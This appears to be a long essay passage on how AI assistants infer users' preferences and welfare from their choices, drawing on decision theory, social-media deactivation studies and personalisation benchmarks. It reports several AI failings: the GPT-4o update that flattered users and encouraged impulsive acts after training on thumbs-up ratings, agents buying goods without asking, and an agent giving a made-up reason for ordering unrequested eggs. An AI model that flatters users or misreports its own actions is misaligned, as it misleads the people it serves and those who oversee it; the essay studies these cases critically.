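He calls a choice hard when the best options are on a par, an idea he takes from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Neither option is better, but they aren't equally good either, because they are good in such different ways. Someone might be torn between becoming a physician, to help others, and a philosopher, to pursue truth. If the two careers were equally good, a slightly higher salary for one should settle the matter, but it probably wouldn't. On Chang's account, the person can commit to one option, which gives them a new reason to prefer it, or drift into one without endorsing it.

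When two options are on a par, a person's choices can look like either a preference or indifference. Villiger gives the example of someone for whom tennis and football are on a par. If they commit to tennis, they will keep choosing it, as if they had always preferred it. If they drift, they may play tennis one week and football the next, as if they were indifferent. An assistant that suggests only tennis after they commit to it treats the preference as settled, although they could as reasonably have committed to football. Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that agents built to optimise several objectives at once are structurally unable to recognise options that can't be ranked.

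Villiger suggests programming a system to flag possible hard choices when the values at stake differ in kind, neither clearly outweighs the other, and several explanations fit the data equally well. But Armstrong and Mindermann showed that several explanations always fit, so the third condition is informative only after someone has decided which explanations to take seriously.

Choosing dinner usually isn't a hard choice in this sense, although giving up meat might be. A diner may be torn between concern for animals and the Sunday roasts that hold their family together. Suppose they order the risotto and, in doing so, decide to become a vegetarian. An assistant that records a preference for meatless food will predict their later orders well but be wrong to assume that the preference existed before they ordered. This fits the view in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct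 their preferences.

Villiger's other case is the transformative choice, a term from the philosopher L. A. Paul. Someone deciding whether to have a child can't know what being a parent will be like for them, and becoming one may change what they care about. Their decision is therefore weak evidence of which life they would value more.

De Font-Reaulx would probably reply that there is still a valuation to find. He defines a person's valuation of an outcome as how they would judge it if they encountered it, so people can value things they have never thought about. That definition works well for scorpions. But becoming a parent may change someone's values, and the definition doesn't settle whether their judgement before or after the change should count.

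More personal data may not help either. Some bioethicists have proposed a program that would use an incapacitated patient's emails and social media posts, as well as population data, to predict what the patient would want. Villiger considers using such a program to decide whether to become a parent. It could generalise from people who watched a similar number of baby videos and went on to have children, but then it would be predicting those people's values. Or it could generalise from the person's own past, such as how warmly they wrote about things they later enjoyed, but none of those things was parenthood.

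## Whether people are happier with what they choose

An assistant that somehow knew a diner's preferences exactly would still have to work out which dish would make them happiest. The usual argument for reading this off their choices has three premises:

1. People choose what they prefer.
2. They prefer what they expect to make them happiest.
3. Their expectations are correct.

If all three premises are true, the diner who ordered risotto is happier with it than they would have been with steak. Menus, defaults and temptation are mostly reasons to doubt the first premise. The other two can be false even when a diner reads the whole menu, orders exactly what they want and never regrets it.

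### A diner who loves meat and avoids it

Suppose the diner loves the taste of steak but thinks it is wrong to kill animals for food. They prefer the risotto, would say so if asked, and will order it again next week. Their preference is real and lasting, but the note "dislikes meat" is false.

The diner might still be happier with the risotto, because guilt could spoil the steak. An imaginary pill that removes guilt for the evening would test whether guilt is the reason for the choice. A diner who only wanted to avoid feeling bad would take the pill and order the steak, while one who cares about the animal would refuse it because it doesn't help the animal. In his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*, Sen called motives like the second diner's "commitment" and pointed out that they break the link between what people choose and how well off they are as a result.

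The second premise is false for that diner. But an assistant that ignores the abstainer's choices and aims directly at pleasure also has a problem. If beef stock would improve the risotto, the assistant would add it, because a diner who never found out would enjoy the meal more, but few people would call that good service.

### Decision utility and experienced utility

The abstainer gives steak little weight when deciding what to eat, but would find it wonderful. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) call the weight an outcome has in a person's decisions "decision utility", which economists infer from choices. They call how good or bad the outcome feels "experienced utility", which is what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by utility in 1789. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates decision utility, even when its designers hope to learn about experienced utility.

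In an example from the paper, a man with severe amnesia owns two toasters. The left one gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast, but he forgets this by the next morning, so he uses either. His choices make him seem indifferent between the toasters, but he gasps when he is shocked, which shows that he isn't. If the left one broke, an assistant with ten years of records of which toaster he used might well order the same model again.

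The amnesiac fails to choose what would make him happiest because his expectations are wrong, so the third premise is the false one in his case. But the abstainer may know exactly how good the steak would taste.

### Choosing the less happy option

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) gave 2,699 people hypothetical decisions to find out how often ordinary choices depart from the second premise. They surveyed patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a representative sample of American adults, and Cornell students.

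One decision was between two jobs. The first paid $80,000 a year and allowed about 7.5 hours of sleep a night. The second paid $140,000 but had unusual hours and allowed only about six hours of sleep. Most participants said both which job they would choose and which would make them happier, or more satisfied with life.

On average, the two answers agreed 83% of the time. Agreement depended heavily on the decision, as some of the Cornell results show:

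| Decision | Choice and expected happiness disagreed | Most common disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Apple or orange | 5% | No clear pattern |
| Visit family or save the airfare | 17% | Saved the money (12%) |
| More money or more time | 19% | Took the money (14%) |
| More sleep or more income | 24% | Took the income (23%) |
| Selective college or sociable one | 25% | Took the selective college (22%) |
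| Follow an interest or a practical career | 38% | Took the practical career (35%) |

(These figures leave out students who expected to be equally happy either way.)

With the two jobs, 23% of the students chose the one with more money while expecting to be happier with the one that allowed more sleep, and only 1% did the opposite. Students who hardly cared might have given two different answers by accident, but such accidents should go in both directions about equally often. In all seven scenarios where one option offered more money, people favoured that option more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. An assistant that inferred what makes people happy from the jobs they accept would probably overestimate the importance of salary.

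Benjamin and colleagues also asked the students how each option would affect 11 other aspects of life. Among options they expected to make them equally happy, students tended to choose the one they thought would give them a stronger sense of purpose, more control over their lives, a happier family or higher status. Their own expected happiness still predicted their choices far better than any other single aspect.

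The second premise is therefore a fair approximation for small decisions and a poor one for some large ones. The researchers included the choice between an apple and an orange as a check on their method, because they could think of no reason except enjoyment to pick one over the other. Choosing an ordinary dinner is similar, so the premise should serve a restaurant assistant better than a careers adviser.

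All these choices were hypothetical, and people may take the higher salary more or less often when the job offers are real. The way the researchers asked also made a difference. In the telephone survey of American adults, only 8% gave conflicting answers about the two jobs. The researchers suspect that some people found the questions hard to follow by phone and gave the same answer twice.

### How people misremember and misforecast

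The third premise requires people to predict their own happiness correctly. They base many of these predictions on memory, and they can misremember how an experience felt.

In an experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, volunteers held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in the water for 30 more seconds while the experimenter slowly warmed it to 15°C, which still hurt. When asked which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 volunteers chose the longer one, even though it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

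The explanation is the peak-end rule. People judge a past episode roughly by averaging its most intense moment and its last moments, and they largely ignore how long it lasted:

remembered utility ≈ (peak + end) ÷ 2

For most volunteers, the pain fell noticeably during the extra 30 seconds, from an average of 8.5 to 4.4 on a scale of 0 to 14. If 8.5 was also the peak, the rule gives the short trial a remembered pain of 8.5 and the long trial about 6.5. Of these 21, 17 chose the long trial. Of the 11 whose pain did not fall much, only five chose it.

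Kahneman and colleagues compare this with total utility, which adds up how the person felt at every moment:

total utility = sum of (how each moment felt × how long it lasted)

They derive this formula from conditions that are hard to reject. One is that adding a period that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant leaves the total unchanged. Another is that making any moment better never makes the whole worse. A third is that improving two episodes by the same amount for the same length of time does not change which is better. Anyone who accepts these conditions must rank the longer cold-water trial below the shorter one.

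The same mistake could happen in reverse at dinner. Suppose a diner spends an hour at each of two restaurants and would rate every minute from 0 to 10.

| | Steakhouse | Risotto restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| How the hour felt | 5 throughout | 3 for 50 minutes, 8 for 5 minutes, 7 for the last 5 |
| Total utility | 300 | 225 |
| Remembered utility | 5 | 7.5 |

The diner keeps going back to the risotto restaurant because of a superb dessert, although they enjoyed their hour at the steakhouse more. The assistant sees the repeat visits and concludes that the risotto restaurant makes them happy.

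These numbers are invented, and the experiments covered more limited experiences than a dinner out. They used short episodes that people sat through passively, such as film clips, loud noises and medical examinations. People also avoid the mistake when it is obvious. In unpublished experiments, participants who compared descriptions of a long and a short trial nearly always chose the one with less pain. Most volunteers in the cold-water study knew which trial had lasted longer, but they compared their memories of the two trials without working out the total pain in each.

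*Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation* (Kahneman and Sugden, 2005) describes two errors people make when they predict how happy a choice will make them. They underestimate how much they will get used to a change in circumstances, and they exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about at the time (the focusing illusion). Someone choosing between flats may think hard about the balcony and forget that they will spend most of the year indoors.

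### Paying people to leave Facebook

People who use Facebook every day have had plenty of chances to learn how it makes them feel. If the three premises hold, taking it away should make them less happy.

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, tested this in the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. They asked 2,743 Facebook users how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for a month. The median answer was $100. They then randomly assigned the 61% who asked for less than $102 either to be paid to deactivate or to keep their accounts.

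Deactivation freed about an hour a day on average. People spent more time watching television alone and more time with family and friends. They also reported being happier, more satisfied with their lives, and less anxious and depressed. The overall improvement was about 0.09 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary). *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (Sunstein, 2026) puts this at 25–40% of the usual benefit of therapy.

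Many participants seem to have learned something from the month off Facebook. Several weeks after it ended, those who had left were using the app about 12 minutes (23%) less per day than those who had stayed. Yet when the researchers asked how much they would want to be paid for another month off, the median was still about $86.

Sunstein finds this puzzling, because people who have just had an unusually good month should want another one without being paid. He suggests that they may have started from their earlier answer and adjusted it too little, or failed to connect a small improvement in mood with being off Facebook. They may not have wanted to be the odd one out. Or they may value Facebook for reasons other than happiness, such as contact with relatives or political news. People who left Facebook did know less about the news afterwards.

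The last explanation weakens his claim that the price should have been zero. A person can notice that Facebook makes them slightly gloomier and still want to see photographs of their niece. The second premise is then false, as it is for the abstainer. If they never noticed the gloom, the third premise is false instead. The experiment shows that at least one premise fails for some users, but not which one. The people who felt better may also not have been the ones who asked for $86, since an average improvement can hide a lot of variation.

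Multiplying $86 by roughly 250 million American users gives $21.5 billion a month. Economists who measure value by what people would accept to give something up would count all of this as a benefit, even though the $86 figure comes from people who had, on average, just been happier without the product.

### The 2020 follow-up

A much larger experiment makes the effect look smaller. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election, all of whom used the platform for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers offered about a quarter of them $150 to stay off for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for one. Because everyone left for at least a week, the two groups had similar reasons to think about how leaving had affected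 them.

Afterwards, participants said how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Leaving Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the many other outcomes they had tested.

An improvement of 0.060 would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of emotional state to about the 52nd. That is around a fifth of the average benefit of psychological interventions such as mindfulness training. The effect of Instagram was larger for women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

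Tracking software showed that other apps took up about three quarters of the time users saved by leaving Facebook, and all of the time they saved by leaving Instagram. The study therefore mostly compares Facebook and Instagram with TikTok, YouTube, web browsers and similar apps, and provides little evidence about life without a phone. Fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the study, so the results may not apply to users who would never consider leaving.

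Facebook users in the comparison group spent about 51 minutes a day on its mobile app. A learner that treated that time as evidence of happiness would infer that Facebook made them happier, when on average it made them slightly less happy.

### Wanting a product not to exist

Individual choices can also fail to reveal a preference that many users share. Sunstein describes a study in which many American college students would demand a substantial sum to give up Instagram or TikTok while everyone else stayed. But many would pay for a plan under which they and other students in their community left together.

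These answers are consistent. A student may rank the options like this:

1. Nobody uses TikTok.
2. Everybody uses TikTok, including me.
3. Everybody uses TikTok except me.

On an ordinary evening, the student can choose only between the second and third options, and opens the app every time because being left out is worse. No record of individual behaviour can reveal the first preference, because no one ever has the chance to act on it alone, and a longer record would only make the app look more popular.

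Asking about prices doesn't settle how much people value these platforms either. In Sunstein's national survey, the median Facebook user would pay $5 a month to use it but would want $99 a month to give it up. People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, but the ratio is often about two to one, far below the roughly twenty to one in this survey. He suspects that some people answer "$5" in protest at paying for something that has always been free. Some may also regard their time on Facebook as wasted.

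### Twitter's ranking and what users wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested how far engagement, such as likes, replies and shares, differs from what users want. In February 2023 they recruited about 800 Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each. One set came from the top of the user's personalised timeline, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement. The other contained the latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated the tweets, including on whether they wanted to be shown similar ones.

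Among political tweets, 62% of those the algorithm selected expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological set, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. Users said the algorithm's selection made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they did not prefer its political tweets to the chronological ones. They slightly preferred its tweets overall, so engagement was of some use as a guide to what they wanted. It was a poor guide for political tweets, where people often reply to something they would rather not have seen.

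An engagement signal records that a tweet provoked a reaction, but not whether the reader liked the tweet. A furious reply and a delighted one both count as engagement.

The researchers also re-ranked the tweets by users' stated wishes. This reduced anger and hostility, but it risked showing people more tweets from their own side and fewer from the other, because many users didn't want to see tweets from opponents. Stated wishes also aren't reports of happiness, since a user might ask for serious news and feel miserable after reading it.

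### Thumbs up for flattery

ChatGPT users can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button after an answer. This seems like a better signal than engagement, since users are giving an opinion, and an angry user can press thumbs-down.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, published on 2 May, the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers, and that it believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

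The update did well in OpenAI's standard automated tests, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the thumbs data, so it is uncertain how much that data contributed. It could have contributed because a thumbs-up records only that a user who chose to rate an answer liked it when they read it. A user who asks whether to resign and start a business rates the answer before resigning. The rating measures how much they liked receiving the advice, but most of the advice's effect on their happiness comes later.

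The trial had a similar weakness. Users who like a flattering model will choose it over a blunter one, so a comparison based on their choices can make flattery look like an improvement, even though the comparison was meant to detect it as a fault.

### If welfare is not happiness

People who equate welfare with getting what one wants can answer much of this evidence. In their view, the abstainer is better off with the risotto, and the student who takes the practical career may be better off as well. They would also say that a Facebook user who accepts a little anxiety in exchange for news from home has made a reasonable trade, and that a researcher who points to the anxiety is measuring the wrong thing.

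This reply is strong when people know what they are giving up. The findings of Benjamin and colleagues support it, since it is not irrational to care about purpose and family. Kahneman and colleagues also concede much of it, since they do not claim that pleasure and pain are all that matters. They offer experienced utility as a standard only where someone has separately judged it relevant.

But the reply does not cover the amnesiac, who has no hidden reason to want electric shocks, or the cold-water volunteers, who wanted less pain but chose more. Preference theorists usually deal with such cases by appealing to what people would want if they were well informed. An assistant would then again need to work out idealised preferences, which nobody has a settled way of computing.

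*Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes a more modest position, that satisfying preferences is only a suitable proxy for welfare. One objection is that people adapt their wishes to what they can get. A diner who has never been able to afford steak may have stopped wanting it. Always giving them risotto would then satisfy their preference, even if steak would make them happier.

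### Errors in reported happiness

A second reply is that reports of happiness are unreliable too. In the cold-water experiment, volunteers misjudged their own pain when they remembered it. The 2020 Facebook survey asked people to summarise four weeks from memory, so their answers could contain the same kind of error. The election fell at the end of those four weeks, and the peak-end rule suggests that it may have influenced their answers disproportionately.

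Random assignment removes some of the problem. If everyone overweights election week by the same amount, the error mostly cancels when researchers compare the two groups. It won't cancel if the people still on Facebook remember the week differently. Participants also knew whether they had left Facebook, and some may have reported feeling better because they thought they were supposed to. Allcott and colleagues tried to limit this with the comparison group's one-week deactivation, but they accept that they cannot rule it out.

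Reports of feelings are still far from arbitrary. In a study of colonoscopy patients, an observer estimated some patients' discomfort every minute. The average of the observer's peak and final estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later ratings. Kahneman and colleagues call measuring experience "a difficult technical problem, not a hopeless quest". They recommend asking people how they feel at the time, or asking separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average, so that duration isn't ignored.

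An assistant can sensibly use such reports as a second source of evidence, since their errors differ from those of choices. If a diner keeps ordering the risotto and keeps rating it two stars, the assistant can learn something from the orders and ratings together that it couldn't learn from either alone.

### Welfare from choices that do not reverse

Some economists want to keep judging welfare by people's choices without assuming that people choose consistently. Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a cautious rule that is central to behavioural welfare economics. Under this rule, option A is better for a person than option B if they never choose B when A is available, whatever the setting.

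Suppose a diner orders whichever of risotto and steak comes first on the menu, but always orders either one over an omelette. The rule ranks both above the omelette but does not rank them against each other. The Boltzmann learner would instead assign equal value to risotto and steak, which is a stronger claim. Bernheim and Rangel also let an analyst discard a choice if there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood the options, as when a diner misreads the menu.

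This approach avoids guesses about anyone's feelings, and it gives no answer where choices conflict. For example, it would draw no conclusion about a smoker who smokes on most evenings but not all. As a result, it often gives little guidance where help would be useful. It also can't detect a mistake that somebody makes every time. If a user opens Facebook every evening, in every setting, the rule ranks it above the alternatives, however the user feels afterwards.

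Other behavioural economists go further and try to work out what a person would choose without bias. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, object that this treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and assumes that removing the shell would reveal the person's true preferences. They see no reason to believe that such an agent exists.

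In one of their examples, a cafeteria customer takes cake when cake is at the front of the display and fruit when fruit is at the front. If he had unlimited attention, self-control and reasoning power, he would know everything about cake and fruit, but logic alone wouldn't determine which he should want. His choices depended on the display because his desires did, and his desires might still depend on it after his reasoning was corrected.

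The objection seems right for choices like this, though it is less of a problem for Bernheim and Rangel's basic rule, which would leave cake and fruit unranked. The objection is weaker when the person is mistaken about a fact. We don't need to assume the amnesiac has an inner rational agent to explain why he would avoid the left-hand toaster if he were told about the shock.

### Whether AI should aim at preferences

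If choices can mislead, happiness isn't everything and a true preference may not exist, an AI system needs a goal other than satisfying preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that satisfying a user's preferences is the wrong target. Preferences change over time and conflict across settings, and then the goal of satisfying them doesn't determine what a system should do. The paper proposes that a system should meet the standards appropriate to its social role, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. A general assistant should try to be a good assistant, and a tool with a narrower job should follow the norms of that job.

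GPT-4o's flattery shows the appeal of the role view, which treats honesty as part of an adviser's job from the start. A good adviser tells a client about a flaw in the business plan, even if the client would rather hear praise and would rate praise more highly. To justify this on the preference view, somebody has to show that the client's deeper preference is for honesty.

Li connects the proposal with a distinction between thin and thick concepts. Thin concepts such as "good" evaluate something without describing it, while thick concepts such as "honest" and "cruel" do both. A thumbs-up is about as thin as a judgement can be. Letting users mark an answer as honest but unwelcome would give the developer much more information and make flattery harder to mistake for help.

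A committee that sets the standards for a good assistant could bring back the paternalism that relying on choices was supposed to prevent. Li adds that negotiation depends on the social institutions available for it, so groups without them could lose out. Defenders of such standards can answer that respecting a client's decisions is part of an adviser's role. For example, a good waiter may mention that the risotto is heavy but will still bring it if the customer orders it.

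Role standards also don't remove the need for much of the original inference. Under them, an assistant shouldn't slip beef stock into the abstainer's risotto or lecture anyone who orders steak. To follow the first rule, it has to know which diner is the abstainer.

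## When to act on an inferred preference and when to ask

An assistant that doesn't know what a diner wants can ask, but questions take up the diner's time, and an assistant that checked every detail would be little help. Asking makes more sense when the assistant is less sure or a mistake would be worse.

Suppose an assistant has to book dinner at one of two restaurants. Booking a vegetarian restaurant for someone who likes meat costs 4. Booking a steakhouse for someone who dislikes meat costs 10, because there is little else there to eat. A question costs 1, the right restaurant costs nothing, and for now the diner always answers truthfully. The numbers are invented, and the unit could be dollars or annoyance. If p is the probability that the diner dislikes meat, the expected costs are:

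- vegetarian restaurant: 4 × (1 − p)
- steakhouse: 10 × p
- asking first: 1

Asking has a lower expected loss than booking the steakhouse when p is above 0.10, and a lower expected loss than booking the vegetarian restaurant when p is below 0.75. The assistant should therefore ask when p is between 0.10 and 0.75.

| Probability of dislike | Vegetarian restaurant | Steakhouse | Ask first | Best action |
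|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.80 | 0.50 | 1 | Book the steakhouse |
| 0.26 | 2.96 | 2.60 | 1 | Ask |
| 0.53 | 1.88 | 5.30 | 1 | Ask |
| 0.84 | 0.64 | 8.40 | 1 | Book the vegetarian restaurant |

After one risotto order, the careful learner in the earlier example put the probability at 0.26. If it didn't ask, it would choose the steakhouse, with an average loss of 2.60. Asking reduces the loss to 1, so it should ask. The overconfident learner put the probability at 0.84, so it books the vegetarian restaurant without asking and calculates an expected loss of 0.64. If the correct probability is 0.26, the average loss from that booking is 2.96, nearly three times the loss from asking.

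An answer is worth more if the assistant can use it again. Suppose it will book ten dinners and learn nothing from how they go. The loss from asking once is still 1, but the expected loss is 100 × p from always booking the steakhouse and 40 × (1 − p) from always booking the vegetarian restaurant. Asking is now best when p is between 0.01 and 0.975, which includes the overconfident learner's 0.84.

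### Options that are acceptable either way

A third restaurant might serve both steak and good vegetarian food. Booking it would mean a loss of 0.5 whatever the diner's tastes, perhaps because it is a slightly longer walk. For a single dinner, this is always better than asking. It is the best option when p is between 0.05 and 0.875, so both learners should book it. The overconfident learner is still wrong about the diner, but its mistake no longer does any harm.

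The third restaurant also lets the diner choose between steak and a meatless dish, which gives the assistant new evidence that it would not get from a vegetarian restaurant.

Over ten dinners, however, the total loss from choosing the third restaurant is 5, while the loss from asking one question is 1. An assistant might therefore book the safe option for a visitor, but ask first when it expects to serve the person for years.

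### Agents that buy and book

The costs above are for a booking. If the assistant only suggests a restaurant, the suggestion already works as a question, and the diner can ignore a bad one, so mistakes might cost a tenth as much. A separate question, which costs 1, would then never be worth asking, because the better guess would cost at most about 0.29.

If the assistant instead pays for a non-refundable dinner for a large party, mistakes might cost five times as much, and it should ask whenever p is between 0.02 and 0.95. Under this rule, the overconfident learner would ask after one risotto order but not after two, when its estimate reaches 0.996. Higher stakes lead a system to ask only if its estimate allows for a large enough chance of error.

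Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents traded real goods without asking anyone. In December 2025, the company's Claude model interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee's agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and agreed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and nobody could intervene. One agent bought its employee a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

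Anthropic points out that the agent had a strikingly accurate model of his tastes. But someone who likes a snowboard may not want a second one, and asking him before buying it would probably have prevented the mistake. The company adds that it doesn't recommend using agents with so little supervision.

People may also fail to notice when an agent serves them badly. In simulated versions of the market, some employees had a weaker model as their agent. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, and the median price was $12. Yet employees rated the two models' deals as equally fair. An assistant that waits for complaints could repeat a mistake for a long time.

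### Storing events and storing traits

The note "ordered risotto on Tuesday with colleagues" is less convenient than "dislikes meat", but an assistant can reinterpret it later. Suppose it learns that the office had booked a set vegetarian menu. The order is then no evidence of the diner's tastes, and the probability that the diner dislikes meat falls from 0.26 back to 0.10. An assistant that stored only "dislikes meat", even with the 0.26 probability attached, can't make this correction because it no longer knows which event the note came from.

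Traits are useful as summaries, and a list of events can reveal more than a diner would like, such as who they were eating with. A reasonable compromise is to store each trait with its probability and a link to the events it was inferred from. If the diner deletes an event, the assistant can recalculate the trait.

An agent's purchases are also hard to investigate when it doesn't record its reasons. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, reports that investor Matt Smith received 72 eggs he hadn't asked for. When he demanded an explanation, the agent replied that it could find no note of why it had chosen four cartons. It then suggested that it had misread the entry for eggs on his shopping list, but eggs weren't on the list. A recorded reason could have shown whether the agent had inferred from something Smith did that he liked eggs or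 had simply made an error.

According to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Google's payment protocol for agents records the information each party saw, which can help in a dispute. But these records don't help a user whose agent buys something they never approved.

### Which inferences people accept

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* introduces a tool that extracts facts from a person's ChatGPT history, draws inferences from them and shows the messages behind each inference. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users rated 215 inferences about themselves. They had picked about half of these, and the tool had picked the rest because it classified them as especially sensitive.

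Participants rated 77% of the inferences as accurate and were mostly curious about them rather than upset. But 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Of the 215 inferences, participants found 22 inaccurate and uncomfortable, and another 15 accurate but uncomfortable. One participant objected that the tool had inferred a habit from a single request, and wanted to reply, "I only asked you one time." Another had been brainstorming for a course, and the tool inferred a personal interest in acting.

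Participants wanted to correct wrong inferences, restrict who could use accurate but private ones, and let temporary ones expire. A diner might correct "dislikes meat", share a nut allergy with restaurants but not advertisers, and let "can't chew steak" expire a week after a tooth extraction. Seeing the original messages helped participants decide what to do.

Participants were also much less comfortable with some uses than others. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average comfort was 3.75 for the AI platform improving its conversations, 2.58 for advertisers, and 2.34 for outside tools that would act on their behalf. They wanted to approve each action such tools took. The researchers warn that these approvals could become an unreasonable burden, so an assistant might ask only when the chance and consequences of a mistake justify it, as in the booking example.

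The participants in this small study knew AI well, but about half found the idea of outside tools taking action too abstract to distinguish from advertising. Their low comfort with it may be partly due to unfamiliarity.

### How well assistants use stored preferences

Even if a stored preference is correct, an assistant has to decide whether it matters to the current request. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* with a benchmark called RPEval. In one of their examples, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to help them sleep. An assistant that applies the preference will recommend strongly rhythmic music, which is wrong for sleep.

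Each test item pairs a request with a preference, and the model must decide how to use it. It can ignore the preference, let it support the answer alongside more general suggestions, or let it dominate the answer. The researchers generated the items with a language model and had people check more than 1,000 of them, which left 953 for the final test. This table gives the percentage of correct decisions for each type of item:

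| | Should ignore | Should support | Should dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86 | 100 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38 | 78 | 82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28 | 34 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 12 | 58 | 82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 84 | 24 |

The models did worst when they should have ignored the preference, even though the prompt told them to consider whether it applied. When an item included several preferences, people judged all of them correctly 73% of the time, compared with 2% to 6% for the models. These models are now old, but newer ones made similar mistakes in the PairPref test described earlier.

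Feng and colleagues also conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. Their results are too mixed to support this. GPT-5 did badly, but the small Qwen model did even worse in the test with single preferences.

Their proposed remedy applies Bayes' rule to the request itself:

probability of an intention ∝ probability of this request given the intention and the preferences × probability of the intention given the preferences

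The first factor captures how someone with that intention would have phrased the request. If a diner whose file contains "dislikes meat" asks for "somewhere my father will love", the wording suggests that the father's tastes matter more tonight, because a diner who wanted a meatless dinner would probably have said so.

The method has a language model rank the possible intentions on each factor, then adds the ranks. On RPEval, this raised the share of answers that used every preference correctly to 24%, from 7% for the best of three ordinary prompts. On failures from a commercial assistant, it got 73% completely right, compared with 48% for a plain prompt. A prompt that only reminded the model to check whether preferences applied got 13%, so adding a warning can make results worse.

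### Who judges the assistants

Researchers often use AI judges to score personalised answers, as Feng and colleagues did for the written part of their test. *PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested the judges themselves. Each of its 403 scenarios had a long conversation, a new request and two possible answers, one that used the person's history properly and one with a deliberate error. A judge saw one answer at a time and decided whether it used the history correctly, too little or too much.

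The four AI judges with published results caught between 32% and 67% of the errors. The one that caught the most also wrongly flagged 25% of the good answers. On a sample of 100 scenarios, two people caught 94% of the answers that used the history too little, compared with 64% for the best AI judge. The AI judges often detected a problem but got its direction wrong. They labeled 27% of the answers that neglected a relevant preference as relying too much on an irrelevant one.

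One scenario contains an error much like the note about the risotto diner. A parent planning a child's birthday party has said that money isn't a concern, but the answer recommends keeping costs low because the parent once skipped an expensive trip to Las Vegas. The judges caught between 63% and 91% of errors of this type. They were much worse at noticing when an answer gave a mild preference too much weight. For example, a woman who urgently needed a dermatologist had said she preferred female practitioners "if possible", but the answer treated this as her main requirement.

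People also caught only 56% of the answers that used the history too much, while two of the AI judges caught more, though people rarely faulted a good answer. When they independently decided whether each piece of information should be ignored, support the answer or dominate it, they agreed only 70% of the time. An assistant may have to ask the user how much a preference should count if even careful readers can't agree on it.

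### Finding preferences through conversation

Asking is useful only if the assistant chooses good questions. Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* with simulated users who each had one to three hidden preferences. An assistant could ask up to ten questions, one at a time. After each reply, it answered the user's original request and succeeded if the answer satisfied every hidden preference.

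When users wanted a restaurant for a trip and had one hidden preference, the four assistants succeeded 77% to 90% of the time. With three hidden preferences, they succeeded 20% to 67% of the time. Success with three preferences also varied widely by subject, and was 87% to 93% for medical questions but 17% to 50% for shopping.

Broad questions tended to work better than narrow ones. In one conversation, a user who avoids spicy food asked for restaurants in Mumbai. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, then restaurant style, then dietary restrictions, which revealed the preference. Qwen2.5-7B kept asking about the food of one Indian state and didn't ask about dietary restrictions until its fifth question. An assistant should start with the question most likely to change its recommendation, which for restaurants is often about dietary restrictions.

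In a related test on summarising documents, the researchers let users comment on a draft instead of only answering questions. GPT-4o-mini's success rate on patents rose from 64% to 100%. The researchers doubt that real users would put in so much effort, and they may be right about long summaries. But a diner can easily respond to "I'm about to book the steakhouse for eight", and a concrete proposal may remind them of something an abstract question wouldn't.

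All four assistants were small, outdated models, so the absolute scores matter less than the drop from one preference to three. Each subject had only ten users, and the AI judge followed its instructions in 74% of the conversations that the researchers checked. The simulated users also knew exactly what they wanted and always answered truthfully.

### Why answers can mislead

Real diners may give the answer they think is polite. Suppose one in five people who dislike meat would say that a steakhouse is fine, to avoid being difficult. If the probability of dislike is 0.26, the expected loss from asking rises to 1 + 0.26 × 0.2 × 10, or 1.52. Asking is still much better than guessing, but the restaurant that serves both kinds of food becomes even more attractive. People may be especially reluctant to object when their boss has suggested the restaurant.

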